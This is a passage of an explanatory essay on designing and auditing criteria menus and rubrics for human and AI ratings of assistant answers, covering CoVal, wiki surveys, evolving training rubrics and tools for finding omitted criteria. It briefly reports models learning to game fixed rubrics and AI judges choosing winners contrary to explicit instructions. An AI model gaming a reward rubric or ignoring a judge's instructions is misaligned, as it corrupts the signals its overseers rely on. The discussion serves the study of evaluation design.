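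The study by CH-Wang and colleagues, for example, turned free-text explanations into a checklist. In a pilot, three annotators explained their highlights in their own words. The researchers sorted these explanations into 20 reasons for liking a passage and 19 for disliking one. The four annotators in the main study then saw these reasons as checkboxes, with an "Other" box for anything else.

None of the 39 reasons mentions leaving a decision to the user. One reason for disliking a passage is that it "dumps too many options on me at once", which a rater could select for the balanced job answer. The researchers designed the list for questions about documents and say advice would need a different one. But a designer who reused the list would repeat the omission, as happened when later projects reused the HelpSteer attributes.

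Coding can also miss comments even when a suitable category exists. For their PRISM analysis, Chen and colleagues wrote rules to detect requests for shorter or longer answers. An independent coder then read 222 comments without seeing the rules or their results. About three quarters of the comments that the rules flagged were real requests, but the rules found only about a fifth of all such requests. They missed indirect ones, such as a wish for more examples. Comments about autonomy would probably be harder to recognise, since length is a simple subject.

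A language model can read the comments and might catch more of these indirect requests. In the study by CH-Wang and colleagues, the model that rewrote the answers received the annotators' reasons as text. But a rewriting model would still have to interpret "too pushy". If it only softened the wording of "you should resign", training would teach politeness, whereas removing the recommendation would teach the trained model to leave the choice to the user.

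Free text has one lasting advantage over checkboxes. If a developer keeps the original comments and someone later points out that the categories omit autonomy, another person can code the comments again, which isn't possible with ticks on a form that never listed autonomy.

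## Can raters write the criteria themselves?

When raters explain their choices in free text, someone else has to turn the comments into criteria. A developer could instead ask raters to write the criteria. Survey researchers have let respondents extend a list of options since at least 2010, and OpenAI let raters extend a list of criteria for AI answers in its CoVal project. Both methods collected many items that the organisers hadn't listed, but the organisers still decided which ones to use.

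### Surveys that respondents help to write

Salganik and Karen Levy developed the *wiki survey*, which begins with a short list of ideas and lets respondents add to it. The New York City Mayor's Office used one in October 2010 while updating the city's sustainability plan. The office supplied 25 ideas, such as requiring all big buildings to make certain energy efficiency upgrades.

Visitors to a website saw two ideas at a time and chose the one they thought would do more for a "greener, greater New York City", or said they couldn't decide. They could judge as many pairs as they liked and add an idea at any point. If the office approved an idea, it joined the pool for later visitors to judge. Over about four months, 1,436 people gave 31,893 responses and contributed 464 ideas.

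An idea's score runs from 0 to 100 and estimates how often it would beat a randomly chosen idea if a randomly chosen respondent compared the two. The website used a simple formula to show results as they came in:

score = 100 × (wins + 1) ÷ (wins + losses + 2)

A new idea therefore starts at 50 and rises to 67 after three wins and one loss. Ideas added later would normally collect fewer votes, so the website showed pairs with few votes more often.

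Participants contributed eight of the ten highest-scoring ideas. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, ran a similar survey about education, and seven of its top ten ideas came from participants. Salganik reports the same pattern in many other wiki surveys.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because participants' ideas made up 91% of the pool after the office approved 244 of the new ones. If both groups' ideas had been equally good, about nine of the top ten would have been participants'. The office's ideas scored higher on average, but participants' ideas varied more and a few were extremely popular, so a survey limited to the office's list would have missed most of the favourites.

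Some of the favourites were new to the office. One participant suggested plugging ships into the electricity grid so they don't idle in port, which connected energy and freight, two subjects the office handled separately. Others were new mainly in their wording. The top idea was to keep drinking water clean by banning fracking in the city's watershed, whereas staff would have written about protecting the watershed in general. The specific wording alone may have won votes, as "the war on terrorism" did in Pew's question about foreign policy.

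The approval step gave the organisers considerable power. The Mayor's Office turned down 220 ideas and the OECD 303, judging them inappropriate or duplicates. Someone has to remove abuse and repetition, but that person also decides whether two ideas are the same. If raters were building a list for the question about leaving a stable job, an organiser might reject "leaves the decision to the user" as a duplicate of "is balanced" before anyone could vote on it.

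### What CoVal collected

About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part in CoVal. Each saw up to 20 invented prompts on subjects where values matter. For each prompt, a model had written four answers from different points of view. Participants ranked the answers, then rated the six supplied criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this) and could add their own.

Hitzig and colleagues used language models to remove entries that weren't criteria, such as "I like this", and criteria that were unclear, irrelevant, too subjective or self-contradictory. About 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained, an average of 15.4 per prompt. Six of those were supplied, so participants must have written about nine. An average of about 17 people worked on each prompt, so there was more than one usable write-in for every two people. In Pew's election survey, by contrast, only 8% of voters named an unlisted issue.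 CoVal's participants had just compared four answers, which probably gave them something to write about.

Some of the resulting criteria cover what fixed lists omit. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, one criterion is that the answer should give arguments for and against so that users can reach their own conclusion. Participants on average rated this criterion positively, though it could be one of the supplied criteria, since the published example doesn't identify who wrote it.

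OpenAI released the criteria in two versions. The full version includes every criterion left after cleaning, even those that contradict each other. To make the core version, Hitzig and colleagues used language models and human review to reword every criterion as something to do, merge criteria with the same meaning, and choose up to four compatible criteria with the highest average ratings for each prompt. About 95% of prompts have four core criteria, and the rest have two or three.

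One prompt reads "economic advantages of polygyny in rural senegal". The table shows what happened to its main criteria.

| Criterion in the full version | Core version |
|---|---|
| Keep a neutral, respectful tone | Kept |
| Give verifiable economic advantages, with sources | Kept |
| Explain the economics with simple analogies | Kept |
| Assess effects on gender equality, including benefits and harms for women | Shortened to a mention of gender equality |
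| Point out patriarchal power and drawbacks for women | No separate criterion |
| Keep to economic advantages, without moral or religious commentary | Dropped |
| Include the Islamic context | Dropped |

Participants disagreed about whether the answer should discuss religion, and the core version omits both positions. The core version does take a side on gender, though a mild one. An answer that covered only the economic advantages, as one participant's or supplied criterion specified, would now fail one criterion in four. The core version keeps the request for analogies, perhaps because nobody had a reason to object to it.

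Choosing compatible criteria doesn't always remove the tension. In another prompt, a parent asked for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay. Under one core criterion, the model should not express personal opinions, but under another, it should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Because both criteria are written down, a critic can remove either one and check whether the ranking of two models changes. Hitzig and colleagues recommend this kind of check, which isn't possible when raters only vote for an answer.

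### How well the criteria predicted preferences

To test CoVal, Hitzig and colleagues recruited 982 people, 685 of whom had taken part in the original study. For each of 140 of the prompts, they took the answer the crowd had ranked highest. A language model rewrote each answer twice, once by adding at most three things the criteria asked for and once by making general improvements. Participants ranked the original and the two rewrites.

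The answer with the higher CoVal score won a little over 60% of individual comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking much better, with the full version putting 75% of pairs in the same order as the crowd and the core version 76%. Averaging cancels out much of the disagreement between individuals, so a score can predict a group's ranking fairly well and still be a poor guide to what one person wants.

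The scores matched the crowd less often on the four original answers, at 61% of pairs with the full version and 58% with the core. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing these figures with the later ones because the answers differed. The later test may have been easier, since one of its three answers came from rewriting the original to meet the criteria.

The test shows that the criteria contain information about people's preferences, but not that this information came from the write-ins. To show that, the researchers would need to compare the full list with the six supplied criteria alone. The two versions ordered about 90% of pairs the same way, which suggests that many of the extra criteria made little difference on these answers. They could still matter for other answers, such as one that met all four core criteria but insulted the user.

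### What happens to a write-in

In New York, later visitors voted on the ideas that the office had approved, but in CoVal only the person who wrote a write-in rated it. CoVal's ratings therefore can't show whether a write-in reflects one person's taste or a concern that most participants would have shared if they had thought of it.

A study of students suggests that far more people can agree with a point than raise it themselves. *Dynamic Surveys* (Lei, Ladenburg and colleagues, 2026) asked an open question and used a language model to sort the answers into topics as they arrived, which respondents then rated and ranked. In a survey of 52 students about what to ask a technology recruiter, only one answer fell under work environment and culture, but 88% of those who rated that topic agreed that it would be helpful. In a survey of 41 students about gaps in their courses, one answer mentioned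 the lack of required networking courses, and 64% agreed.

It is easy to agree that a topic is helpful, and four of the six recruiter topics ranked above work environment, which came fifth. But a single mention was clearly a poor measure of how many students cared about a topic. If one rater writes "leaves the decision to the user" on a feedback form, the other raters might consider it essential or pointless, and the only way to find out is to show it to them.

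CoVal's scoring rule can also give a write-in more weight than a supplied criterion that many people rated. The full version multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Suppose 16 people give a supplied criterion an average of +3, because some like it and others don't. It contributes 3 × 2 = 6 points. A write-in that its author rates +9 contributes 9 × 1 = 9 points, because nobody else could rate it and lower the average.

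Write-ins can also bring back the splitting effect. Suppose five participants each write, in different words, that the answer should leave the decision to the user, and each rates it +8. Together the five criteria contribute 40 points. If OpenAI had supplied the criterion and all 16 participants had rated it +8, it would have contributed 16. Five people independently raising the same concern suggests that it matters, but probably not that it matters more than a criterion everyone supports. The core version avoids this by merging repeated criteria.

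Showing write-ins to others also creates difficulties. Fewer people rated topics that appeared late in Lei and colleagues' surveys. The researchers designed their ranking to give lower scores to topics with few ratings, so a low position could mean that a topic was unpopular or that it appeared late. Some students also found it tiring to rank ten or more topics. The New York website avoided long lists by showing only two ideas at a time.

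The order of the steps matters too. Wiki surveys risk anchoring visitors, as CoVal's supplied criteria do, because visitors see other people's ideas before adding their own. Lei and colleagues asked their open question before showing any topics. A feedback form could do the same by having raters read two answers, write down what matters and only then rate a few criteria from earlier raters. It could also use the New York method of showing less-rated criteria more often. But each judgment would take longer, and the first raters would have few criteria to rate.

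### Where the organisers' choices return

Letting raters write criteria moves some decisions from the designer to the raters, but the designer still makes others, starting with whom to recruit. Only people who take part can write criteria. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which describes the data collection behind CoVal, reports that participants had to read English and that about a third lived in the United States. New York's visitors were not a random sample of residents either.

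OpenAI also chose the prompts and supplied the first six criteria for each. It based the prompts on rules that reasonable people might dispute in its Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour. This suits a study of values, but it limits what participants can object to. Someone who thinks career advice should consider the user's family may never have seen a prompt that brought this to mind.

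Cleaning can remove a concern along with bad wording. A participant who writes "don't be bossy" about the job question may mean that the answer should leave the decision to the user. A language model could reasonably class the comment as too subjective to check. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that quirks of the cleaning models affect such decisions, and they released the full version partly so that others can examine the results.

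The limit of four favours criteria that many people like over those that a few people consider vital. Suppose 4 of 16 participants rate a criterion +10 and the other 12 rate it 0. Its average is 2.5, so it ranks below a criterion that everyone rates +3. A longer list would keep more minority concerns, but trying to satisfy all of them could make an answer very long. Hitzig and colleagues note that long answers are already a problem with the full version.

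OpenAI made further choices when it used the participants' judgments to revise the Model Spec. Researchers and a reasoning model looked for places where participants disagreed with the rules, and turned the disagreements into proposed changes. The company's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They considered risks that participants hadn't been asked about, such as large-scale political manipulation. OpenAI did not check the final proposals with participants, and says its interpretation may not match what they meant.

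This resembles the approval step in New York, but the decisions are harder to trace. The Mayor's Office accepted or rejected ideas as participants wrote them, whereas OpenAI had to infer general rules from judgments about individual answers, and two people could infer different rules from the same judgments. For example, if participants preferred the balanced answer to the job question, the rule might be about careers, large financial decisions or advice in general.

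### Criteria that change as people read answers

People may not know what they want until they see some answers, even when they are free to write any criterion. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed nine professionals using EvalGen, a tool for building automatic checks of a model's output. The model had to pick up to three well-known people, places or organisations from a tweet and describe each in a sentence. Participants graded outputs as good or bad and chose the criteria for the tool to apply.

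Participants could write their own criteria from the start, but six immediately asked the tool to suggest some, and one did so after writing a single criterion. The other two graded some outputs first and then asked for suggestions. Most participants were pleased with GPT-4's suggestions. They deleted some and usually added only one or two criteria of their own. Offering people a ready-made list may therefore lead them to edit it rather than write their own, even when they are experts.

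Their criteria changed as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing a new kind of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants began by requiring every item the model picked to be a proper noun, but after reading more outputs, they wanted to require only that most were.

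The new criterion may be what these two already wanted, or they may have lowered their standards to suit the model. A study of nine people doing one short task is too small to show which is more common. The distinction matters for training because if raters loosened a criterion whenever the model failed it, training on that criterion would stop correcting the model.

One of the two raters who relaxed the proper-noun criterion also twice gave an output a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades. Consistent grades therefore don't always reflect a stable preference. A rater who has changed their mind may keep applying the old standard so that their earlier grades don't look wrong.

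Drift means that the answers raters see influence which criteria they write. If every sampled answer to the job question leaves the choice to the user, raters have little reason to write a criterion asking for that, and may think of it only when an answer says "you should resign". CoVal's participants compared four answers written from different viewpoints before writing any criteria, which probably helped. But they wrote their criteria only once, so they couldn't react to faults that a model might develop later.

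Raters' standards also change over months. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) examined votes on pairs of unchanged models. The share of votes rating both answers bad rose significantly for 17 of 18 models, and the average rise across all 18 was 1.40 percentage points a month. After the researchers subtracted the change in votes on other unchanged models, the average rise fell to 0.19 points a month. Most of the rise was therefore common to all the models, as one would expect if raters were becoming stricter.

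*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) uses a similar correction for ratings of research ideas. Participants rated the same control ideas in two waves, and the researchers subtracted any change in those ratings from the second wave's ratings of AI-generated ideas. They warn that an improvement measured by the first wave's standards might disappear under the second wave's. These corrections work when raters become stricter about everything, but they can't show that raters have begun to care about something new, such as whether an answer pressures the user, unless someone asks the raters.

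### Rubrics that change during training

Some developers now revise rubrics while a model is learning, partly because models learn to game fixed ones. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) began with human-written rubrics. At each training step, they sampled eight answers from the model in training and eight from a comparison model, either the original model or the version from the previous step. OpenAI's o3-mini compared the answers in pairs and wrote weighted criteria for differences that the rubric didn't cover. After removing duplicates, the method added about eight criteria per prompt.

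The researchers illustrate the need for this with a question about how to test for carbon dioxide. The rubric rewards an answer for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds the useful fact that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and another adds an unnecessary detail about solubility, but both get full marks. Comparing the two could produce a criterion that rewards the useful addition or penalises the unnecessary one.

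They also give a mathematical reason for adding criteria. Suppose that the true value of an answer is a weighted sum of all the criteria that matter, and that the rubric contains only some of them, with the right weights. Then

difference between the training updates ≤ S × (total absolute weight of the missing criteria)

The left side compares the average update from the incomplete rubric with the one a complete rubric would give. S measures how strongly the probabilities of the model's answers respond to small changes in the model. Adding a criterion that matters lowers the upper limit on the right, but the actual difference may be much smaller than that limit, for instance when all the answers meet the missing criterion. The result doesn't support adding criteria that don't matter.

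Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct on everyday prompts with several kinds of rubric. The table shows how often the resulting models won on two tests in which another model compares answers.

| Rubric used in training | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 50.0% |
| Human-written criteria | 46.4% | 28.0% | 52.4% |
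| Also a fixed set of general requirements | 44.4% | 30.3% | 53.8% |
| Also new criteria from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 51.1% |
| Also new criteria from comparisons with the original model | 54.0% | 31.5% | 55.7% |
| Also new criteria from comparisons with the previous version | 55.0% | 30.4% | 56.5% |

Criteria from comparisons did better than criteria from single answers in every column. On AlpacaEval, comparisons with the previous version added 8.6 points to the result for human-written criteria, but only 2.4 after correcting for length. Much of the gain therefore probably came with longer answers, even though some of the new criteria discouraged excessive detail.

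In this method, o3-mini makes the value judgments. Suppose the original model leaves the job decision to the user and the newer one recommends resigning. The comparison would show the difference, but o3-mini could reward either "gives a clear recommendation" or "leaves the decision to the user". Its instructions allow only criteria based on one of the two answers, so it also can't add a consideration that neither answer reflects. Li and colleagues combined several models partly to avoid the blind spots of any single one.

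Models also write the new criteria in several related methods. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains a rubric generator alongside the model that answers, and argues that a fixed rubric can be too strict early in training, when every answer gets a low score. *DR Tulu* (2025) applies evolving rubrics to a research assistant that searches the web and must support its claims with retrieved text. Revising a rubric seems especially useful there, because whoever writes the first version can't know what a search will find.

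These methods differ in how they treat criteria that the model has mastered. *RARE* (2026) replaces them with checks of remaining differences in quality, keeping the number of criteria and their maximum scores fixed. This stops the rubric from growing but removes the safeguard that a mastered criterion provides. *EvoRubric* (2026), a separate method from *EvoRubrics*, keeps the whole original rubric and retires mastered criteria only from its collection of new ones. This offers more protection if the original rubric contained the mastered criterion.

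Revision can also push rubrics towards whatever is easiest to check. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) compared rubrics for 100 prompts during training. The share of criteria that were only labels fell from 20.9% to 9.9%, and the share that gave a concrete expected value rose from 10.1% to 18.0%. For a problem about the area of a rectangle, the later rubric states the equation. Expected values help a verifier grade mathematics, but they can't show whether career advice respects the user's choice.

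A changing rubric is harder for outsiders to inspect. In Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric experiments, training revised 45.2% of the criteria for HealthBench and 60.6% of those for another medical dataset. Training a model on the final rubric from the start produced only 5.0% and 20.7% of the full method's gains in two comparisons. The order of the revisions apparently mattered, so publishing the final list would reveal only part of what shaped the model.

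Developers can involve people again without asking them to write formal criteria. *Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) infers a rubric from the comments that experts leave in the margins of a text, then refines it in several rounds. In one example, refinement added criteria for organisation, clarity and positive feedback. Across six professional fields, refinement mainly helped the rubrics cover more of the criteria in a reference list, and overall agreement with that list improved in four fields. In some fields, the rubrics also gained more criteria that didn't belong. An expert reviewing the rubric could delete those, but it would still lack any concern that no expert had commented on.

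## How could a criteria menu be audited?

Auditing a menu means testing whether it omits something raters care about and whether its divisions and weights determine which answers win. Six checks cover most of this. Their order matters because once raters have read the list, auditors can no longer learn what those raters would have mentioned without it.

### Recording the menu

The auditor starts by collecting the exact wording of every criterion, the form's instructions, the weights, and the names or roles of the people who wrote them. The auditor should also record any alternatives to scoring a listed criterion, such as an "other" box or a "does not apply" button, and whether what raters enter there affects the score. The record should include criteria that the writers considered and rejected, so that readers can tell deliberate omissions from oversights.

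The auditor also needs to record how the criteria combine and which model applies them. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of applying the same written principles to pairs of answers. In one, a language model read all the principles and picked the better answer. In the other, a model voted on each principle separately and the majority decided. The two methods picked the same answer only 73% of the time.

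Different models also interpret the same principle differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed on which answer it favoured in about 73% of cases, compared with 81% for one model run repeatedly. A developer who switches judge models may therefore change how the criteria are interpreted, even if their wording stays the same.

This step takes little effort if the people who wrote the menu are available. It can reveal undocumented weights, duplicate criteria and free-text fields that never affect the score, but it can't reveal a consideration that nobody thought of.

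### Asking for reasons before showing the list

Next, a random subsample of raters compare two answers and explain their choice in their own words, before seeing any criteria. Two people then independently sort the reasons under the menu's criteria and count those that fit none of them. If 3% of raters would mention a particular concern, a sample of 100 has about a 95% chance of including at least one rater who does. But a concern about autonomy may come up only when users ask for advice, so the auditor needs enough raters for each kind of prompt.

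Reading and sorting the reasons takes most of the effort. Coders should mark doubtful cases, such as "too pushy", instead of forcing them into a category. This step also misses concerns people have but don't think of. The auditor can partly correct for this by showing the new reasons to a second sample and asking how much each one matters.

Experts can supply criteria in the same way. *DoGBench* (2026), a test of how well AI agents write documentation for users, compares its rubrics with criteria collected independently from project maintainers. On 21 items, the rubrics contained an average of 89.2% of what the maintainers had asked for, weighted by priority. An auditor can look for omissions in the remaining tenth. But users, who have to learn from the documentation, might have named other gaps.

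A quicker method is to show reviewers the finished rubric and ask whether anything important is missing. Two human auditors did this for each sampled task in *Claw-Eval* (2026), another test of AI agents, and judged that the vast majority of rubrics covered the key conditions for success. Their approval is weaker evidence than the comparison with the maintainers' criteria because they had read the list first. The mechanics who saw an incomplete fault tree underestimated what was missing, despite their expertise.

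Reviewers may notice more of what a list omits if they see an answer that satisfies it. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes an answer designed to satisfy the current rubric, and an independent reviewer flags what that answer lacks. For the job form, such an answer could be accurate, complete and safe, and still order the user to resign. A reviewer who wouldn't have thought of autonomy when reading the three headings might object to that answer immediately.

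### Comparing forms in an experiment

The auditor can then test whether a suspected omission changes judgments. In a split-ballot experiment, one random group uses the existing form and the other uses a version with the missing criterion added. Suppose 10% of raters with the existing job form prefer the answer that says "you should resign", but only 5% do so when the form includes "leaves the decision to the user". The number of people needed in each group is roughly

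n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and 0.84 gives the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For 10% and 5%, the formula gives about 430 people per group. The number rises steeply as the difference shrinks.

| Share with the existing form | Share with the new form | People needed per group |
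|---|---|---|
| 15% | 5% | 140 |
| 10% | 5% | 430 |
| 6% | 5% | 8,150 |

These figures assume that each person makes one judgment. Raters usually make many, and one person's judgments resemble each other, so each extra judgment adds less information than one from a new rater would. To allow for this, the auditor multiplies the required number of judgments by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of judgments per person and ρ measures how alike one person's judgments are, from 0 to 1. With 20 judgments each and a ρ of 0.1, a group needs about 1,250 judgments from 63 people. With a ρ of 0.5, it needs about 4,500 judgments from 226 people.

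Extending the experiment to trained models costs far more. If the auditor trains only one model per form, each from 430 raters, the two models could differ by chance. A better plan is to divide each group's raters at random into several sets and train a model on each set's ratings. The differences between models from the same form then show how much variation to expect from raters and training alone. Kern and colleagues' five-screen experiment lacked this comparison. An auditor who can't afford to train assistants could train only reward models and have them score the same answers.

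AI raters make the experiment much cheaper, since one model can use both forms. The comparison is still needed even if the model reports its confidence, because Reiter and colleagues found that stated confidence followed a model's tendency to repeat its own label more closely than its agreement with people. Putting six tweets in one prompt also lowered average confidence about offensive language by 6.6 percentage points, even though the tweets were the same.

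A split-ballot experiment can only test criteria someone has already thought of adding. It can also show that two forms give different results, but not which results are better.

### Predicting overall preferences from menu scores

In the fourth step, the auditor looks for omissions that nobody has suggested. One group of raters chooses the better answer in each pair without seeing the menu, and another group scores the same answers on the menu's criteria. The auditor uses part of the data to learn how the scores relate to the choices, then predicts the remaining choices from their scores. If the predictions are much worse than they could be, the menu may lack something that influenced the choices.

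The highest accuracy a menu's predictions could reach is hard to know. Suppose two raters agree on 70% of pairs. A perfect predictor would always name the more popular answer, and might match an individual rater more often than another rater does. If opinion divides 82 to 18 on every pair, two raters agree about 70% of the time, but the perfect predictor is right 82% of the time. If raters are unanimous on 40% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest, the perfect predictor is right only 70% of the time. A menu that predicts 70% of choices could therefore be complete or have a serious gap. Collecting several judgments on each pair helps the auditor distinguish these cases.

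The result also depends on whose scores the auditor uses. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied human ratings from the MultiPref dataset. They predicted a winner only when one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Predictions from a rater's own scores contradicted that rater's overall choice in 0.6% of 2,707 comparisons. When the researchers replaced those scores with the average of other raters' scores, the figure rose to 28.8%. Using one other rater's scores caused a similar increase, so averaging didn't cause the rise.

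The prediction can mislead an auditor whether it uses other people's scores or the rater's own. If it uses other people's scores, disagreement about how accurate or complete an answer is can look like a missing criterion. The rater's own scores can hide a real omission, because the rater may have expressed the missing concern through a listed criterion. Running the prediction with each set of scores at least shows how much the conclusion depends on which set is used.

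The auditor should also use a fixed calculation to make the predictions, instead of having a language model make them from the menu. Clifford and colleagues point out that a model can bring in criteria missing from the menu. The predictions may then be accurate because of the criteria the model added.

### Tools for finding unlisted features

An auditor can read the pairs that the menu predicts wrongly. Large datasets contain thousands of them, so researchers have built several tools to speed up the search.

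*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined an open reward model trained on 160,800 pairs of texts from Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. GPT-4 Turbo marked which of 19 features, chosen in advance, each text had. Two were the intended qualities, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other 17 included eloquence and positive tone. A regression then estimated how much each feature changed the reward.

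Other things being equal, the trained model gave harmless texts 2.09 points more than harmful ones, with rewards ranging from about −8.5 to 6.2. An earlier version, not trained on this dataset, gave harmless texts 0.85 points less. The bonus for eloquence fell from 1.40 points to 0.81, so the trained model still rewarded a quality nobody had meant to teach it.

In 26% of pairs, the trained model gave the higher score to the answer that people had rejected. The model wasn't necessarily wrong. In 73% of all pairs, GPT-4 Turbo labeled the two answers the same for helpfulness and harmlessness, and when the researchers read the texts themselves, they also found them often hard to tell apart. The raters may have been guessing or using other criteria. GPT-4 Turbo's labels were also only yes or no, so two harmless answers counted as equal even if one was safer.

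*SEAL* can measure only features that someone has listed, so it is better at confirming what an auditor already suspects than at finding something unexpected. But Revel and colleagues also tested the model by rewriting answers, which an auditor could do too. They changed the style of 1% of the pairs while trying to preserve the meaning, and the model's agreement with human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Changes in how positive the texts sounded were the only significant cause. For the job question, an auditor could change only whether an answer leaves the decision to the user and see how the reward changes.

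*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) derives criteria from raters' choices. A language model reads two answers and the rater's choice, then proposes principles that could explain the choice, such as preferring the more polite answer. Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining principle to many pairs of answers, and the method keeps those that match more choices than they contradict.

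The researchers looked for biases by generating 400 candidate principles from 1,000 pairs of responses, picking out suspicious ones by hand and testing them on about 13,000 preferences. A principle favouring numbered lists matched people's choices in 73.4% of the cases where it applied in AlpacaEval and 71.6% in PRISM. Another principle favoured taking a definitive stance without nuance (for example, "you should resign"). It matched 57.1% of the relevant choices on Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, but only 49.1% in PRISM, which is no better than guessing.

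The standard version of the method drops principles that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. This removes many flukes, but it could also remove a principle about respecting the user's decisions if few prompts ask for advice. An auditor could avoid this by running the search on advice prompts alone.

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) start with the answers instead of the choices between them. A small neural network learns 32 features, each a common way that paired answers differ, and about four are active in a typical pair. A language model describes each feature in words, and the researchers keep only the descriptions that remain accurate on new pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, with length held constant.

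An auditor can distinguish *measurable preferences*, the differences that the answers contain, from *expressed preferences*, the differences that raters reward or punish. For example, if both answers in every pair leave a decision about a job to the user, the votes can't show whether raters care about that. An auditor can check whether the answers differ in this way before paying for any ratings.

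The PRISM and Community Alignment datasets show how much the answers matter. Participants in both began conversations about values. In PRISM, the answers differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model engaged at all. In Community Alignment, one model was asked for four answers with diverse values, and those differed more in content.

Several of the features bear on the job question.

| Feature of the answer | Source of the ratings | Change in win rate | Share of pairs with the feature |
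|---|---|---|---|
| Gives direct advice instead of asking clarifying questions | Anthropic's dataset | +7% | 24% |
| Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | Reddit | +8% | 12% |
| Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | PRISM | −8% | 23% |
| Makes the answer depend on the person's preferences and circumstances | Community Alignment | +1% | 12% |

The last feature is the closest to respecting the user's choice, and it made almost no difference to which answer won. But the average could hide a split between people who strongly like answers with this feature and people who strongly dislike them.

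Across seven datasets, the features achieved on average 67% of a full reward model's improvement over guessing. A language model classified 60.4% of the explanations written by Community Alignment raters as matching at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for features chosen at random from the inactive ones. The other 40% could be vague or could give reasons that the tool missed.

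Movva and colleagues also compared their method with an older one, Inverse Constitutional AI, using each method's ten strongest features on each of five datasets. Of the 50 features per method, 43 of theirs significantly predicted people's choices, compared with 28 of the older method's. Their method isn't suited to finding missing criteria about factual accuracy, because the text representations it uses are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct, so they removed questions with objectively correct answers.

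Newer versions of Inverse Constitutional AI try to improve the principles. Clifford and colleagues discard weak ones early and rewrite mediocre ones using examples where they succeeded and failed. Agreement between the language model's verdict and the majority vote rose from 73.4% to 78.4%, but the model's accuracy in predicting people's choices rose only about one point. In *Democratic ICAI*, model-generated personas debate each choice and produce several competing explanations for it. This could bring out reasons that a single explanation would miss, although a model still writes them all.

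*PReMISE* (2026) proposes ways to evaluate lists of criteria derived from preferences, including checking how often the criteria apply and how many independent qualities they measure. The paper's own list of 20 criteria measured about 15 independent qualities, and 58% of the criteria applied to a typical prompt. A rival method's criteria applied to 3% of prompts. A low rate isn't always a fault, because a criterion about personal decisions, for example, should rarely apply.

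All of these tools have categories of their own. People choose the features in *SEAL*, and language models name them in the other tools. The number of features is also a choice. When Movva and colleagues raised it from 32 to 128 for Community Alignment, the number of distinct features rose from 24 to 72, but the larger sets didn't predict choices any better.

An auditor can test a tool that searches for missing criteria by removing a known one, such as safety, from the menu. If the tool can't rediscover it, its failure to find other omissions is little evidence that none exist. Findeis and colleagues ran a related test with invented preferences, such as cats over dogs and lemon over raspberry ice cream, and their tool often recovered rules close to the originals. Real omissions are likely to be harder to find because they are mixed with many other reasons for preferring a response.

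### Changing the weights and divisions

The fifth step uses ratings the developer already has and requires little more than a spreadsheet. The auditor merges similar criteria, splits broad ones, removes criteria one at a time and changes the weights, then counts how often the winner changes. This can show which results depend on arbitrary design choices, but it can't detect an omission, because the auditor can't reweight a consideration that was never scored.

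Trying a few sets of weights could miss the one that reverses a result. Pan and colleagues instead calculate whether the same answer wins under every set of weights that the designer allows. Suppose answer A is more complete, while answer B is briefer and leaves the decision to the user. If each criterion counts as met or not met, then

A's lead = weight of completeness − weight of brevity − weight of leaving the decision to the user

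The weights add up to 1. If each can range from 0.2 to 0.6, A's lead over B ranges from −0.6 to 0.2, so the menu doesn't determine a winner. If the designer caps the weight of completeness at 0.45, B wins under every permitted set of weights, and the auditor can report that B's win depends on that cap.

Pan and colleagues tested this approach on HUMAINE, another set of human ratings. Declaring limits on the weights settled another 2.5% of comparisons. These verdicts contradicted people's overall choices 3.9% of the time, compared with 0.9% for verdicts where one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The comparisons still unsettled are good candidates for human review.

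AI judges often pick a winner when the criteria don't determine one. In one study, researchers gave six open models the exact results for pairs of answers on five criteria. They told the models not to pick a winner when the criteria conflicted, and specifically not to count which answer won more criteria. With reasoning switched off, the models still picked winners in 9% to 81% of 1,345 conflicts. In 577 cases, a model chose the same answer after the researchers swapped the order of the two answers, and every time it was the answer that won more criteria.

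A judge that counts criteria will reproduce the splitting effect even if the form has no weights. An auditor should therefore repeat the merging and splitting with the actual AI judge as well as in a spreadsheet.

Reasoning almost eliminated violations when the rule was explicit, leaving 2 in 9,720 judgments. It helped less when the rubric didn't explain how to trade one criterion against another. Given such a rubric and the text of the answers, GPT-6.1-sol left the assumption behind its verdict unstated in 29.8% of 400 conflicts.

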